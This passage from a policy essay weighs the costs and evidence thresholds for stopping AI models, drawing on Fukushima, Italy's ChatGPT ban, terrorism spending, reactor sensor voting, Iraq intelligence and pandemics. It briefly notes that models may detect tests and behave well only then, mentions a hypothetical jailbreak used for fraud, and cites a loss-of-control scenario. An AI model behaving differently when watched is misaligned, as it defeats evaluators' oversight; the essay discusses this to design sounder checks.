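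*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) traces the effect on household bills and then on deaths. Between January 2011 and December 2014, electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied on nuclear power for 28% of its supply, and by 14% in Okinawa, which had used none. Companies needed a ministry's permission to raise prices and had to justify each request by their costs. This helps the study because a surge in demand, perhaps from a cold winter, did not itself push prices up.

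The economists used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities for 2007 to 2014. When electricity prices rose, households used less electricity a month or two later, with the sharpest cuts in winter. Most Japanese homes heat with electricity, and cold weather became deadlier when and where electricity cost more. Neidell and colleagues estimate at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014.

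"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" concludes that closing Japan's nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident did more harm than good, because the accident itself killed fewer people. The paper attributes 1,280 deaths in 21 cities to the higher electricity prices that followed the closures. It attributes 1,362 deaths to the accident, 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The closures therefore killed more people than the accident only if they also caused deaths outside those cities. That is very likely, because the cities hold 28% of the population, and the same death rate everywhere would give about 4,600 deaths.

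A more serious problem is the comparison with deaths in the evacuation, which closing the other reactors could not have prevented. The benefit of the closures was in preventing another accident, so it depends on how likely one was and how bad it would have been. On the study's figures, if an accident like Fukushima kills about 1,360 people, the closures had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to save as many people as they killed. That seems very unlikely, though a far worse accident was possible. In the spring of 2011 nobody could be sure that other plants did not share Fukushima's weaknesses, so a few months' closure for inspections is much easier to defend than one that kept nearly all of Japan's reactors idle for years.

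It is also uncertain how many of the deaths were caused by higher prices. The government was urging people to save electricity at the same time, with different targets for different regions. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Regions that were short of power may have had both higher prices and stronger appeals, so a study of prices could wrongly attribute some of the appeals' effect to prices. But the price study found deaths in cold weather rather than hot, which makes it less likely that the two studies are counting the same ones. A peak in world oil prices in 2012 would also have raised bills somewhat even with the reactors running. On the other hand, the 1,280 deaths do not include any caused by smoke from the extra fuel.

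The ministry could have prevented some of this harm without restarting a reactor. It had to approve each price increase, and each time it could have asked how more expensive heating would affect people in cold homes and paid part of their winter bills.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, objecting that its developer, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. Its preferred measure was whether a programmer published a release, meaning a version of a program ready for others to download. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by about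 half relative to Austria and France over the first two working days of the ban, then recovered.

The result is less certain than it sounds. Releases are rare, and the daily chance of one fell from about 2.4% to about 1.2%. That is a fall of about half, but the margin of error runs from roughly a tenth to nine-tenths. There was no significant change in three other measures of activity, or among programmers who listed no organisation.

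Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that the losses fell mainly on people with older accounts and on those with 15 followers or fewer, who may be less skilled. The evidence on followers is weak. Releases fell by an estimated 1.1 percentage points both among programmers with few followers and among those with many, and the only difference was that the estimate for the first group was more precise. A broader measure of output fell only among those with few followers, but that result was barely statistically significant.

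The two economists later revised the study as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and changed their account of who lost and who gained, which is a good reason not to base policy on the early breakdown. The revised version also gives reasons why the ban might not have affected programmers at all. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout, so the study measures the loss of one product rather than of AI help in general.

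A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian programmers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. It adds that this is probably an underestimate, because the average includes people who got round the ban. If a third of programmers did so, for example, productivity among the rest would have fallen by about 13%.

Many Italians at least looked for a way around the ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other European Union countries chosen to resemble it before the ban. Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers lost two days' work mainly because they were busy setting up these tools. That may be right, but the pattern would have been the same if programmers had simply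 worked more slowly until they had ChatGPT back.

People who reached ChatGPT through a VPN were still exposed to the data practices that the authority objected to, so the ban prevented less harm than it would have if everyone had obeyed it. The ban would have displaced harm, rather than merely failing to prevent it, if Italians had switched to a chatbot that handled their data worse or installed a free VPN that sold their browsing history. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured interest in circumvention tools, not the harm that came from using them. The Italian ban is therefore good evidence that people react within days, but weak evidence about displaced harm.

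### Working out the sum

The cases above fit a simple formula:

net benefit = harm avoided − direct cost − displaced harm

All three terms must use the same unit and cover the same period. Harm avoided excludes harm that continues because people evade the measure. Direct cost is what people lose by going without, plus the cost of running the measure. For baggage screening, it includes lost airline revenue, which Blalock and colleagues roughly estimate at about $1.1 billion in a single quarter. Displaced harm is the number of people who switch, multiplied by the average harm each then causes or suffers.

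In a hypothetical example, fraudsters discover a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards) for a hosted model with a million users. A thousand people use it to write scam messages, and each causes £10,000 of losses in a month. The provider needs a month to repair the model, and a regulator is deciding whether to order it to shut the model down until then. The provider would do this on its own servers, so nobody could regain access with a VPN.

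The stop would prevent £10 million of fraud. The other 999,000 users would each lose work worth about £2, even after finding other tools. But 600 of the fraudsters would download an open-weight model whose weaker safeguards make scams easier to write, and each would cause £12,000 of losses. About 300,000 ordinary users would switch to the same model, and its poorer advice would cost them an average of £4. The second column of figures shows the result if only 300 fraudsters switched.

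| Hypothetical one-month stop | 600 fraudsters move | 300 fraudsters move |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | £10.0m | £10.0m |
| Direct cost | −£2.0m | −£2.0m |
| Displaced harm from fraudsters | −£7.2m | −£3.6m |
| Displaced harm to ordinary users | −£1.2m | −£1.2m |
| **Net benefit** | **−£0.4m** | **+£3.2m** |

The order does more harm than good if more than about 567 of the thousand fraudsters move. If 600 move, the order still reduces the harm from fraud, but by less than the £1.2 million that ordinary users lose (300,000 people losing £4 each). A regulator who considered only the criminals would have approved it.

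The average loss of £2 would be far too low an estimate for some users, such as the network defenders who lost access to two AI models in June 2026.

Displaced harm also depends on how long the stop lasts. Switching takes time, so the harm may be small in the first few days and grow as people find and learn to use the alternative. It may also continue after the stop ends, since a fraudster who has a working open-weight model has little reason to go back. If the provider could repair the flaw in three days, the regulator would need to redo the calculation for a three-day stop, and the result might well change.

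### When displacement is negligible

Bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people on March 11, 2004. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, examined train travel, road traffic and fatal accidents over the following months. Spaniards avoided the trains, much as Americans had avoided planes, but highway traffic fell and there were no extra deaths on the roads. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain had less of a car culture, that good public transport helped people return to the trains within two months, and that decades of terrorism had made one more attack less frightening.

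The American data give some support to the point about cars. In late 2001, driving increased most in states with many miles of major highway per inhabitant. People can only switch to transport that is available to them. After the bombings on London's public transport in July 2005, Ayton, Murray and Hampton, in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, found fewer journeys on the underground and more by bicycle. Over six months there were 214 more cyclist casualties than expected, an increase of 15.4%, but no detectable increase in car accidents. Counting only car accidents would therefore have missed the additional harm in London.

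For an AI stop order, displaced harm should be negligible if the other available models are about as safe, or if none of them has the dangerous ability. Suppose a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can give real help with making a biological weapon and no other available model can. Would-be attackers may switch to a weaker model, but they will get less help from it. Ordinary users may also be worse off after switching, but their loss is likely to be small compared with the danger. This protection lasts only until another developer releases a model with the same ability. Pausing a model that nobody outside the company uses displaces no users, although the research may move to another developer.

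Anyone who opposes a restriction can say that the harm will move elsewhere, and the provider of a stopped model has a motive to say so. In the example above, a regulator who believed this without evidence would assume that all thousand fraudsters would move, calculate that stopping the model would cause a net loss of £5.2 million, and leave it running. If only 300 would have moved, leaving it running would cost the public £3.2 million. The regulator can test the claim by asking rival providers how many new accounts they gain in the first days of a stop, and by watching downloads of open-weight models and reports of fraud.

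## How much evidence is enough to act

The regulator in the fraud example knew that criminals were using the jailbreak. More often, an authority has only a worrying test result or an informant's tip, and must decide whether to act before anyone can confirm it. The authority needs to know how likely a danger must be to justify the harm a stop order would cause.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss it would cause if nobody acted, e the share of that loss that the order would prevent, and C the cost of the order, including displaced harm. An authority that acts pays C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents an average loss of p × e × L. Acting is worthwhile when

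p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by eL gives the threshold, the lowest probability that justifies acting:

p > C / (eL)

Suppose that withdrawing a hosted model for a month would cost $200 million. The danger, if real, would do $50 billion of damage, and the withdrawal would prevent half of it. The withdrawal is then worth its cost if the probability that the danger is real is above 0.8% ($200 million divided by $25 billion). A regulator who thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is real should therefore act.

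The threshold for acting is low because a missed emergency costs far more than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes $200 million. Missing an emergency saves that $200 million but allows $25 billion of preventable damage, for a net cost of $24.8 billion, 124 times that of a false alarm. Acting therefore loses money overall only if false alarms outnumber real emergencies by more than 124 to 1.

The threshold also depends on the order, so the same evidence can justify one order and not another. If the regulator could get the same protection by switching off only the dangerous function, at a cost of $20 million, a probability of 0.08% would be enough. If the model were open-weight and an order would prevent only 2% of the damage, the threshold would rise to 20%.

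### Waiting for better evidence

The formula treats the decision as now or never, but an authority can often wait a week for a better test. Waiting may avoid a false alarm, and it may also let some of the damage happen. If the test will show for certain whether the danger is real, waiting is better than acting at once when

(1 − p) × C > p × d × e × L

where d is the share of the preventable loss that the delay lets through. The left side is the average saving from false alarms avoided, and the right side is the average damage done in the meantime.

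In the example above, suppose the regulator puts the probability at 2%. Acting at once is worth $300 million on average, so the basic rule favours it. But waiting saves an average of $196 million by avoiding false alarms and costs $500 million × d, so it is better if the delay would let through less than 39% of the preventable damage. If the damage would build up evenly over the month, the regulator should wait, because a week's delay would let through about a quarter of it. The regulator should act now if criminals could do half the damage in a weekend. There is less reason to wait if the test can make mistakes.

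Economists reach similar conclusions in other fields. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a simple model of climate policy in which waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and a tipping point may be close. It also matters whether the decision can be undone. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, restates the standard investment result that an irreversible commitment under uncertainty should generally need more than a positive expected value. An order to delete a model's files should therefore need stronger evidence than an order to suspend it. The same reasoning applies to releasing an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it.

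Some evidence about a technology emerges only when people use it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish what people learn by using a technology more widely from what they learn as time passes. Wider use may spread a danger that no one can reverse, while waiting delays the benefits. In their model, the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how fast a technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They assume that growth can't be reversed, which fits an open-weight AI model better than a hosted one.

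The risk of delay also depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of operating a model, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far its abilities advance, not how long the advance takes. A 1% monthly chance of catastrophe from operating a model comes to about 11% over a year. Each week a regulator spends investigating a running model therefore adds risk, but waiting to decide on a pause in training may add little, provided that the regulator decides before the next stage of training begins.

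A pause can give people time to learn, but its value then depends on how much they learn. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Doing safety research first and resuming development later cuts this to 8%, even if the research is barely productive enough to keep both the risk and the delay within set limits. These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on a guess about how much protection a month of safety research provides, which, as Gan says, nobody has measured.

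The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Several AI companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. A safeguard that is much less burdensome than withholding the model needs much less evidence to justify it, so it was reasonable to add one on evidence that fell well short of proof.

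### Working backwards from the cost

An authority often has no good estimate of p, but it can still use the formula to calculate the probability at which a measure would break even, then judge whether the danger could plausibly be that likely.

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, did this for American spending on domestic security, which was about $75 billion a year higher than before the attacks of September 11, 2001. They assumed that, of every 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed, older measures and a more watchful public prevented 50 and the new spending prevented another 45. With e at 0.45, they worked out how often attacks of different sizes would have to threaten the country for the new spending to pay for itself.

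| Type of attack | Loss from one attack | Break-even number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Car bomb in Times Square | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 5 every 6 years |
| Nuclear bomb in Manhattan | $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart write that the new spending would have to stop all 1,667 of the car bombs to be worthwhile. By their formula, it would have to stop only 45% of them, or 750 a year. That is still about two a day, far more than terrorists were attempting in the country.

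Some measures are justified under this method. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied it to the $3 billion a year that the FBI spends on counterterrorism. If that work prevents 90% of the damage from terrorism, it pays for itself by stopping one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years, which some people will find plausible. Strengthened cockpit doors also appear to be worth their cost, but air marshals do not. An average for the whole $75 billion hides these differences, so an authority should test each measure separately.

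Officials at the Department of Homeland Security often used a scoring system that could not give such answers. They rated a possible target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack at up to 80 points combined, then added up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100, whereas multiplying by a likelihood of zero would have given zero.

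One objection is that attacks were rare because the spending worked. A decade without a major attack is weak evidence against this. If terrorists had attempted five attacks on the scale of September 11 every six years, and the combined security measures had stopped 95% of them, the chance of a decade without a successful attack would still have been about two in three. Mueller and Stewart argue more convincingly that so many large plots would have left traces. In the twelve years after September 11, the authorities disclosed 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States. Those terrorists killed 19 people, and few of them could have done large-scale damage.

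But plots that terrorists never started would leave no trace. Mueller and Stewart answer that there were few plots even in the first months after the attacks, before most of the new measures were in place. This is some evidence against the claim that domestic measures deterred plots, but by then the United States had also driven al-Qaeda from its base in Afghanistan, and the $75 billion does not include the cost of doing so.

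Other critics think that probabilities matter little when the possible loss is so large. Allison (2009), in *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, points out that Cold War policymakers thought nuclear war unlikely and still did everything feasible to prevent it. Allison adds that the right response differs relatively little whether the chance of nuclear terrorism is 1% or 20%. This is correct for a cheap measure. A $1 billion programme to secure nuclear material, if it were 45% effective, would pay for itself at an annual probability of 0.04%, so it is worthwhile at either figure. But the $75 billion of general security spending breaks even at 3.3%. It would return 30 cents per dollar at an annual probability of 1% and $6 per dollar at 20%.

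### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that includes 10 spies. A lie detector set to catch 80% of the spies would flag 1,606 people, of whom 1,598 would be loyal. A higher threshold would flag only 41 people but miss 8 of the 10 spies. Both results assume a more accurate test than the research on lie detectors supports.

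The National Research Council explains that the number of errors depends on the test's accuracy, the cutoff for a positive result, and the base rate, which is how common the condition is among those tested. People tend to ask about accuracy and forget the base rate.

Suppose a regulator checks AI models for a dangerous ability that 1 in 1,000 of them has. The test gives a false alarm on 5% of safe models and misses 10% of dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 models, 10 are dangerous and the test detects 9 of them. It also raises about 500 false alarms among the other 9,990. Only 9 of the roughly 509 alarms, or 1.8%, are real.

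The alarm can justify a stop even though 98% of such alarms are false. Before the test, the chance that a given model was dangerous was 0.1%, well below the 0.8% threshold in the earlier example. A positive result raises it to 1.8%, above the threshold. If only 1 model in 10,000 were dangerous, the same result would raise the chance to just 0.18%, and the regulator should not act on it alone.

The National Research Council recommends that agencies, if they use lie-detector tests at all, treat a failed test as a reason to investigate and not as grounds for action against the employee. An AI regulator should usually treat a failed test of an AI system the same way. The exception is when the probability of harm is already over the threshold for acting and the damage could happen before a second test is ready.

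### Voting among signals

A regulator can reduce both kinds of error by combining several signals. Engineers have done this for decades in nuclear plants, where an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and a missed one could be disastrous. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains the reasoning. If either of two sensors can shut down the reactor, one faulty sensor can cause a needless shutdown. If two of three sensors must agree before the reactor shuts down, a single fault can neither cause a needless shutdown nor prevent a necessary one.

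The reactors in the manual have four sensors for each measurement, and any two can trigger a shutdown. The fourth lets engineers take one out of service for testing and still require two of the remaining three. Both readings must be of the same measurement, so one low pressure reading and one high power reading don't trigger a shutdown. If the protection system loses power, the reactor shuts down.

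Suppose the AI regulator has three independent signals, each with the 5% false-alarm rate and 10% miss rate of the earlier test. If any one of them can trigger a stop, there is no false alarm only when all three stay silent, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The regulator misses a danger only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. If two must agree, the rates are

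false alarms = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

misses = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The last two columns below assume that 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous and use the costs from the earlier example.

| Signals needed for a stop | False alarms | Misses | Chance that an alarm is real | Average net benefit per model checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only signal | 5% | 10% | 1.8% | $12 million |
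| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% | −$4 million |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 12% | $23 million |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% | 85% | $18 million |

Requiring two of the three signals produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer dangerous models than relying on a single signal, and it gives the best result here. Acting whenever any one of the three goes off misses almost nothing, but does more harm than good. Most of its alarms come from one signal while the other two stay off, which is evidence that the model is safe. In those cases, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 0.02%, lower than before anyone tested it.

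These figures hold only if the signals fail independently, and often they don't. If half of each signal's errors come from a fault that affects all three at once, requiring two signals produces false alarms 2.7% of the time instead of 0.7%, and misses 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%. The chance that an alarm is real falls from 12% to about 3%. If the signals share all their errors, using three is no better than using one.

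In real reactors, shared faults account for most of the risk that the shutdown system fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System* studied one family of American designs from 1984 to 1998. It estimated that the automatic system would fail to shut down the reactor about seven times in a million attempts, and that 99% of this risk came from several components failing for the same reason. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, describes how a wrong maintenance practice at the Salem plant in New Jersey caused the shutdown relays to stick. The Commission warns in its guidance on digital systems that shared faults can also cause false alarms.

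Different tests of an AI model can easily share the same errors. Three laboratories may use the same questions, or three agencies may rely on one company's report. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass every test before release. At least one signal should therefore come from outside testing, such as records of how people are using the model.

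### The case for invading Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

Part of the failure was that many reports repeated the same error. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence and had made it up. His account reached Washington in about a hundred separate reports, but they did not corroborate one another because they all came from him.

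Analysts also misread Iraq's years of obstructing weapons inspectors, which looked like proof that it was hiding something. But Iraq also wanted its neighbours to believe it might have banned weapons, and it resented inspections as an attack on its sovereignty, so it had reasons to obstruct inspectors whether or not it had the weapons. Evidence raises the probability of a danger only if that evidence would be less likely without the danger. The agencies also had reason to fear missing an emergency, since they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and failed to stop the September 11 attacks.

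Secrecy made these mistakes harder to correct. The classified assessment recorded disagreements, such as the view of Department of Energy experts that some aluminium tubes were more likely to be for rockets than for enriching uranium. The public version left out many of the doubts. Most people outside the government could not examine the evidence, and many assumed that officials knew more than they could say.

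It is less clear that political pressure changed the intelligence itself. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that officials had not pressed analysts to alter their judgments, though it thought the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. Pressure could still harm the decision in other ways. Some members of the administration had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since the 1990s, and the September 11 attacks put them in a much stronger position to argue for it.

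Vice President Dick Cheney had also proposed a very low threshold. Mueller and Stewart quote him as saying in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon, "you have to pursue it as if it were true". This is a sensible rule for opening an investigation, but using it to start a war would mean treating a 1% chance as a certainty and ignoring the cost of the war.

Prewar estimates of the Iraq war's cost were far too low. At the end of 2002 the White House budget director suggested $50 billion to $60 billion. For a war certain to prevent a nuclear attack that would do $5 trillion of damage, a cost of $60 billion is justified if the probability of the attack is above 1.2%. Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes later put the cost at $3 trillion, which raises that threshold to 60%. Nobody could have known the final cost in advance, but a long occupation was a foreseeable risk,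 and leaving it out made weak evidence look sufficient.

The administration also gave little weight to the value of waiting. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. By March they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and their chief said the remaining work would take months. Waiting had a real drawback, because Iraq was cooperating partly out of fear of the troops on its border, who could not stay there indefinitely. Still, a few more months of inspections would have been a very small burden compared with the war.

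An authority that may have to act on secret evidence can guard against some of this by writing down its estimates of p, L, e and C separately before it decides, so that a minister who wants a particular answer has to change a number that others can see. It can also record dissent, trace each report to its original source, and show the full file to an independent reviewer with security clearance. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that any law on stopping AI must settle what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. American law settles neither question, and the company that received the June 2026 order disputed the evidence behind it.

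### When the possible loss is human extinction

As the possible loss grows, the formula's threshold approaches zero, so almost any frightening story would seem to justify a stop. Mueller and Stewart value a life at $6 million to $7 million. At $6.5 million each, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $52,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A $200 million order that would prevent half of that loss would be worthwhile even if the danger had only a 1 in 130 million chance of being real.

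*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much risk of extinction a planner acting for everyone's benefit should accept in exchange for the wealth that highly capable AI could bring. If the risk comes all at once when AI takes over, the planner should accept less than 0.28%. Even at the low estimates of risk associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid the risk. These results apply to the decision to accept the technology at all, which is different from deciding whether to stop one model for a month.

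That difference matters because a large L does not make an order effective. If other developers carry on, stopping one model for a month may barely change the chance of extinction. If it would prevent one such catastrophe in two million, e is 0.0000005 and the threshold returns to about 0.8%. Mueller and Stewart similarly argue that people who fear nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing nuclear attacks, not on guarding buildings.

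An order may also create extreme risks. A long pause might let a less careful developer take the lead, or deprive defenders of a tool they need against a pandemic. If an order cut the chance of extinction by one in a million through one route but raised it by two in a million through another, multiplying the net increase by an enormous loss would make the order look very harmful. The authority has to estimate both effects, because counting extreme losses on only one side can justify any policy, including doing nothing.

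Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert every one whose prevention passes its own cost-benefit test, because the decisions affect one another. If ten dangers each seemed to justify spending 10% of consumption, preventing all of them would use up all consumption.

Nobody can estimate a probability as small as 1 in 130 million for a new technology, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger. Before basing its decision on the size of the possible loss, an authority can reasonably ask for some evidence that would be unlikely if the danger were absent, such as a repeatable test result. It can still act on dangers without precedent, because a laboratory can demonstrate an ability before anyone has used it to do harm.

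None of these replies justifies ignoring a credible risk of 1%. If the loss is extinction, the evidence is sound and the order would reduce the danger by even a thousandth, $200 million is a trivial price, and a regulator that demands proof could miss the worst possible emergency. An extreme loss also changes how the regulator should combine its signals. In the voting example, requiring two of the three signals is best while the possible loss is below about $2 trillion. Above that, the regulator should act on any one signal and accept a false alarm for one safe model in seven. Alarms will then be so frequent that the response to each should cost as little as possible, which usually means starting with a small, reversible step.

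## Acting early in reversible steps: lessons from pandemics

If most alarms are false, the first response should be one that officials can make quickly and reverse easily. In 1976 the United States government could have responded this way to a possible influenza pandemic. It moved quickly, but it made several decisions at once, including one it couldn't reverse.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

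In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began falling ill with fevers and coughs. Most of those tested had that winter's ordinary influenza. But by February 13, three laboratories had identified a swine influenza virus in samples from five soldiers, one of whom had died. The swine virus resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it.

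Army doctors identified 13 patients in all, according to *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006). None of the nine patients the doctors interviewed had been near pigs, and blood tests suggested about 230 infections among recruits. But the outbreak was already over. The last of the 13 had entered hospital on February 9. Later that month doctors tested 95 more patients at the base and found the swine virus in none of them. Nobody ever isolated it outside the base.

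That was reassuring but not conclusive, because the 1918 pandemic had also begun with a spring outbreak at an army base, months before the disease became widespread. The government's vaccine advisers met on March 10 and recommended immunising the population, though one member wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead. Three days later the Center for Disease Control (CDC) sent the health secretary a memo with four options, ranging from leaving the matter to the market to vaccinating everyone. The CDC recommended vaccinating everyone.

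There was a real deadline because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next winter's supply and usually slaughtered the roosters at that point. Once they did, they could not start again for several months. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress appropriated $135 million.

Vaccination began on October 1, after delays over children's doses and the manufacturers' refusal to release any vaccine until the government protected them against injury claims. More than 40 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. Doctors began to report more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. Swine flu had still not reappeared, so officials suspended the programme on December 16 and never resumed mass vaccination. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review,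 puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 cases among 45 million.

### Two decisions in one

The next health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) list seven features of the decision, including "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided". Their closing chapter, *Reflections*, explains that the egg deadline applied only to making the vaccine. The government could have ordered it in March and thrown it away if nobody needed it. Injecting people had no such deadline and could not be undone. They would have made mass vaccination wait for a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

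The combined decision was also hard to revisit. Congress's auditors said afterwards that the health department needed fixed points for formal reconsideration. The CDC's director, David Sencer, replied that officials had reviewed the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg answer that the early reviews had nothing to test the decision against. The programme's advocates cited a "strong possibility" of a pandemic but refused to put a number on it, so there was no estimate to lower when months passed without a single case. They also relied on unstated assumptions, for example that one dose would be enough for everybody. If doctors won't give probabilities, Neustadt and Fineberg would prefer to ask a question that an adviser named Alexander had put to Sencer: what evidence, about what and by when, would make us change course, and to what?

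One of the advisers later explained the committee's reasoning with a four-box table, much like the one for false alarms and missed emergencies. He saw avoidable harm to health in only one box, a pandemic without a programme. The March memo similarly treated a false alarm as only a waste of money, and left out side effects and the damage to the CDC's reputation if the pandemic never came.

Sencer and Millar, who led the programme, still defend it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They write that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and that they feared a pandemic would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who advised the government in 1976, also stands by his call for immediate vaccination. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg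 that they could have vaccinated their populations within two months of a second outbreak, but even if they were right, many people could have caught influenza in that time.

Counting deaths alone, the programme is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Guillain-Barré syndrome kills roughly one patient in twenty, so 450 cases would mean about 23 deaths. Suppose that in a pandemic, vaccinating people in advance would have saved 10,000 more lives than vaccinating them from a stockpile. By the threshold formula, vaccinating in advance was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.2%. In March most experts thought a pandemic was unlikely, but more likely than that. By October, after a Southern Hemisphere winter without swine flu, the chance was much lower, and it is unclear whether it was still above 0.2%.

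Nobody knew the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome in March, but a smaller start might have revealed it with less harm. If officials had first vaccinated a million of the people most at risk and then waited a few weeks, there would have been about ten extra cases, which might have been enough to notice. Instead, they found the problem after 40 million injections, when they could do little except stop.

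### The cost of delay in early 2020

Britain made the opposite mistake with COVID-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry sums up the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late". By March 13, 2020, it was clear that the country had several times as many cases as officials had estimated. The government introduced voluntary restrictions on March 16 and a compulsory lockdown on March 23. The inquiry thinks that if the milder restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. It makes the same point about the autumn, when Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown, while England began with weak measures and locked down on November 5.

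An even smaller step would have been to test a random sample of the population, which would have shown ministers how fast the virus was spreading without restricting anyone. Wood and colleagues (2024) point out in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that the first such testing began only on April 25. British laboratories could already process 1,500 tests a day on March 11, and a fraction of the capacity they had by March 20 would have been enough for a useful survey.

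The inquiry's estimate that locking down a week earlier would have meant 23,000 fewer deaths in England comes from Knock and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They estimate 48,600 deaths in the first wave. In their model, locking down a week earlier lowers that to 25,600, with a margin of error from 15,900 to 38,400, and locking down a week later raises it to 132,800. Delay adds far more deaths than earlier action prevents because the epidemic was growing exponentially. Knock and colleagues also say that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier.

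In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to how the inquiry had presented this result. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticises the summary for saying that modelling had "established" the number. More importantly, the regulator confirmed with one of the modellers that the scenario started both the lockdown and the voluntary measures a week earlier, so the 23,000 is not an estimate of what an earlier lockdown alone would have achieved. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definite but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week late.

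Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports further objections from the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They correctly point out that the model depends on assumptions nobody can test, such as how people would have responded to earlier restrictions. Their claim that the 23,000 figure did not come from a study in a scientific journal is wrong.

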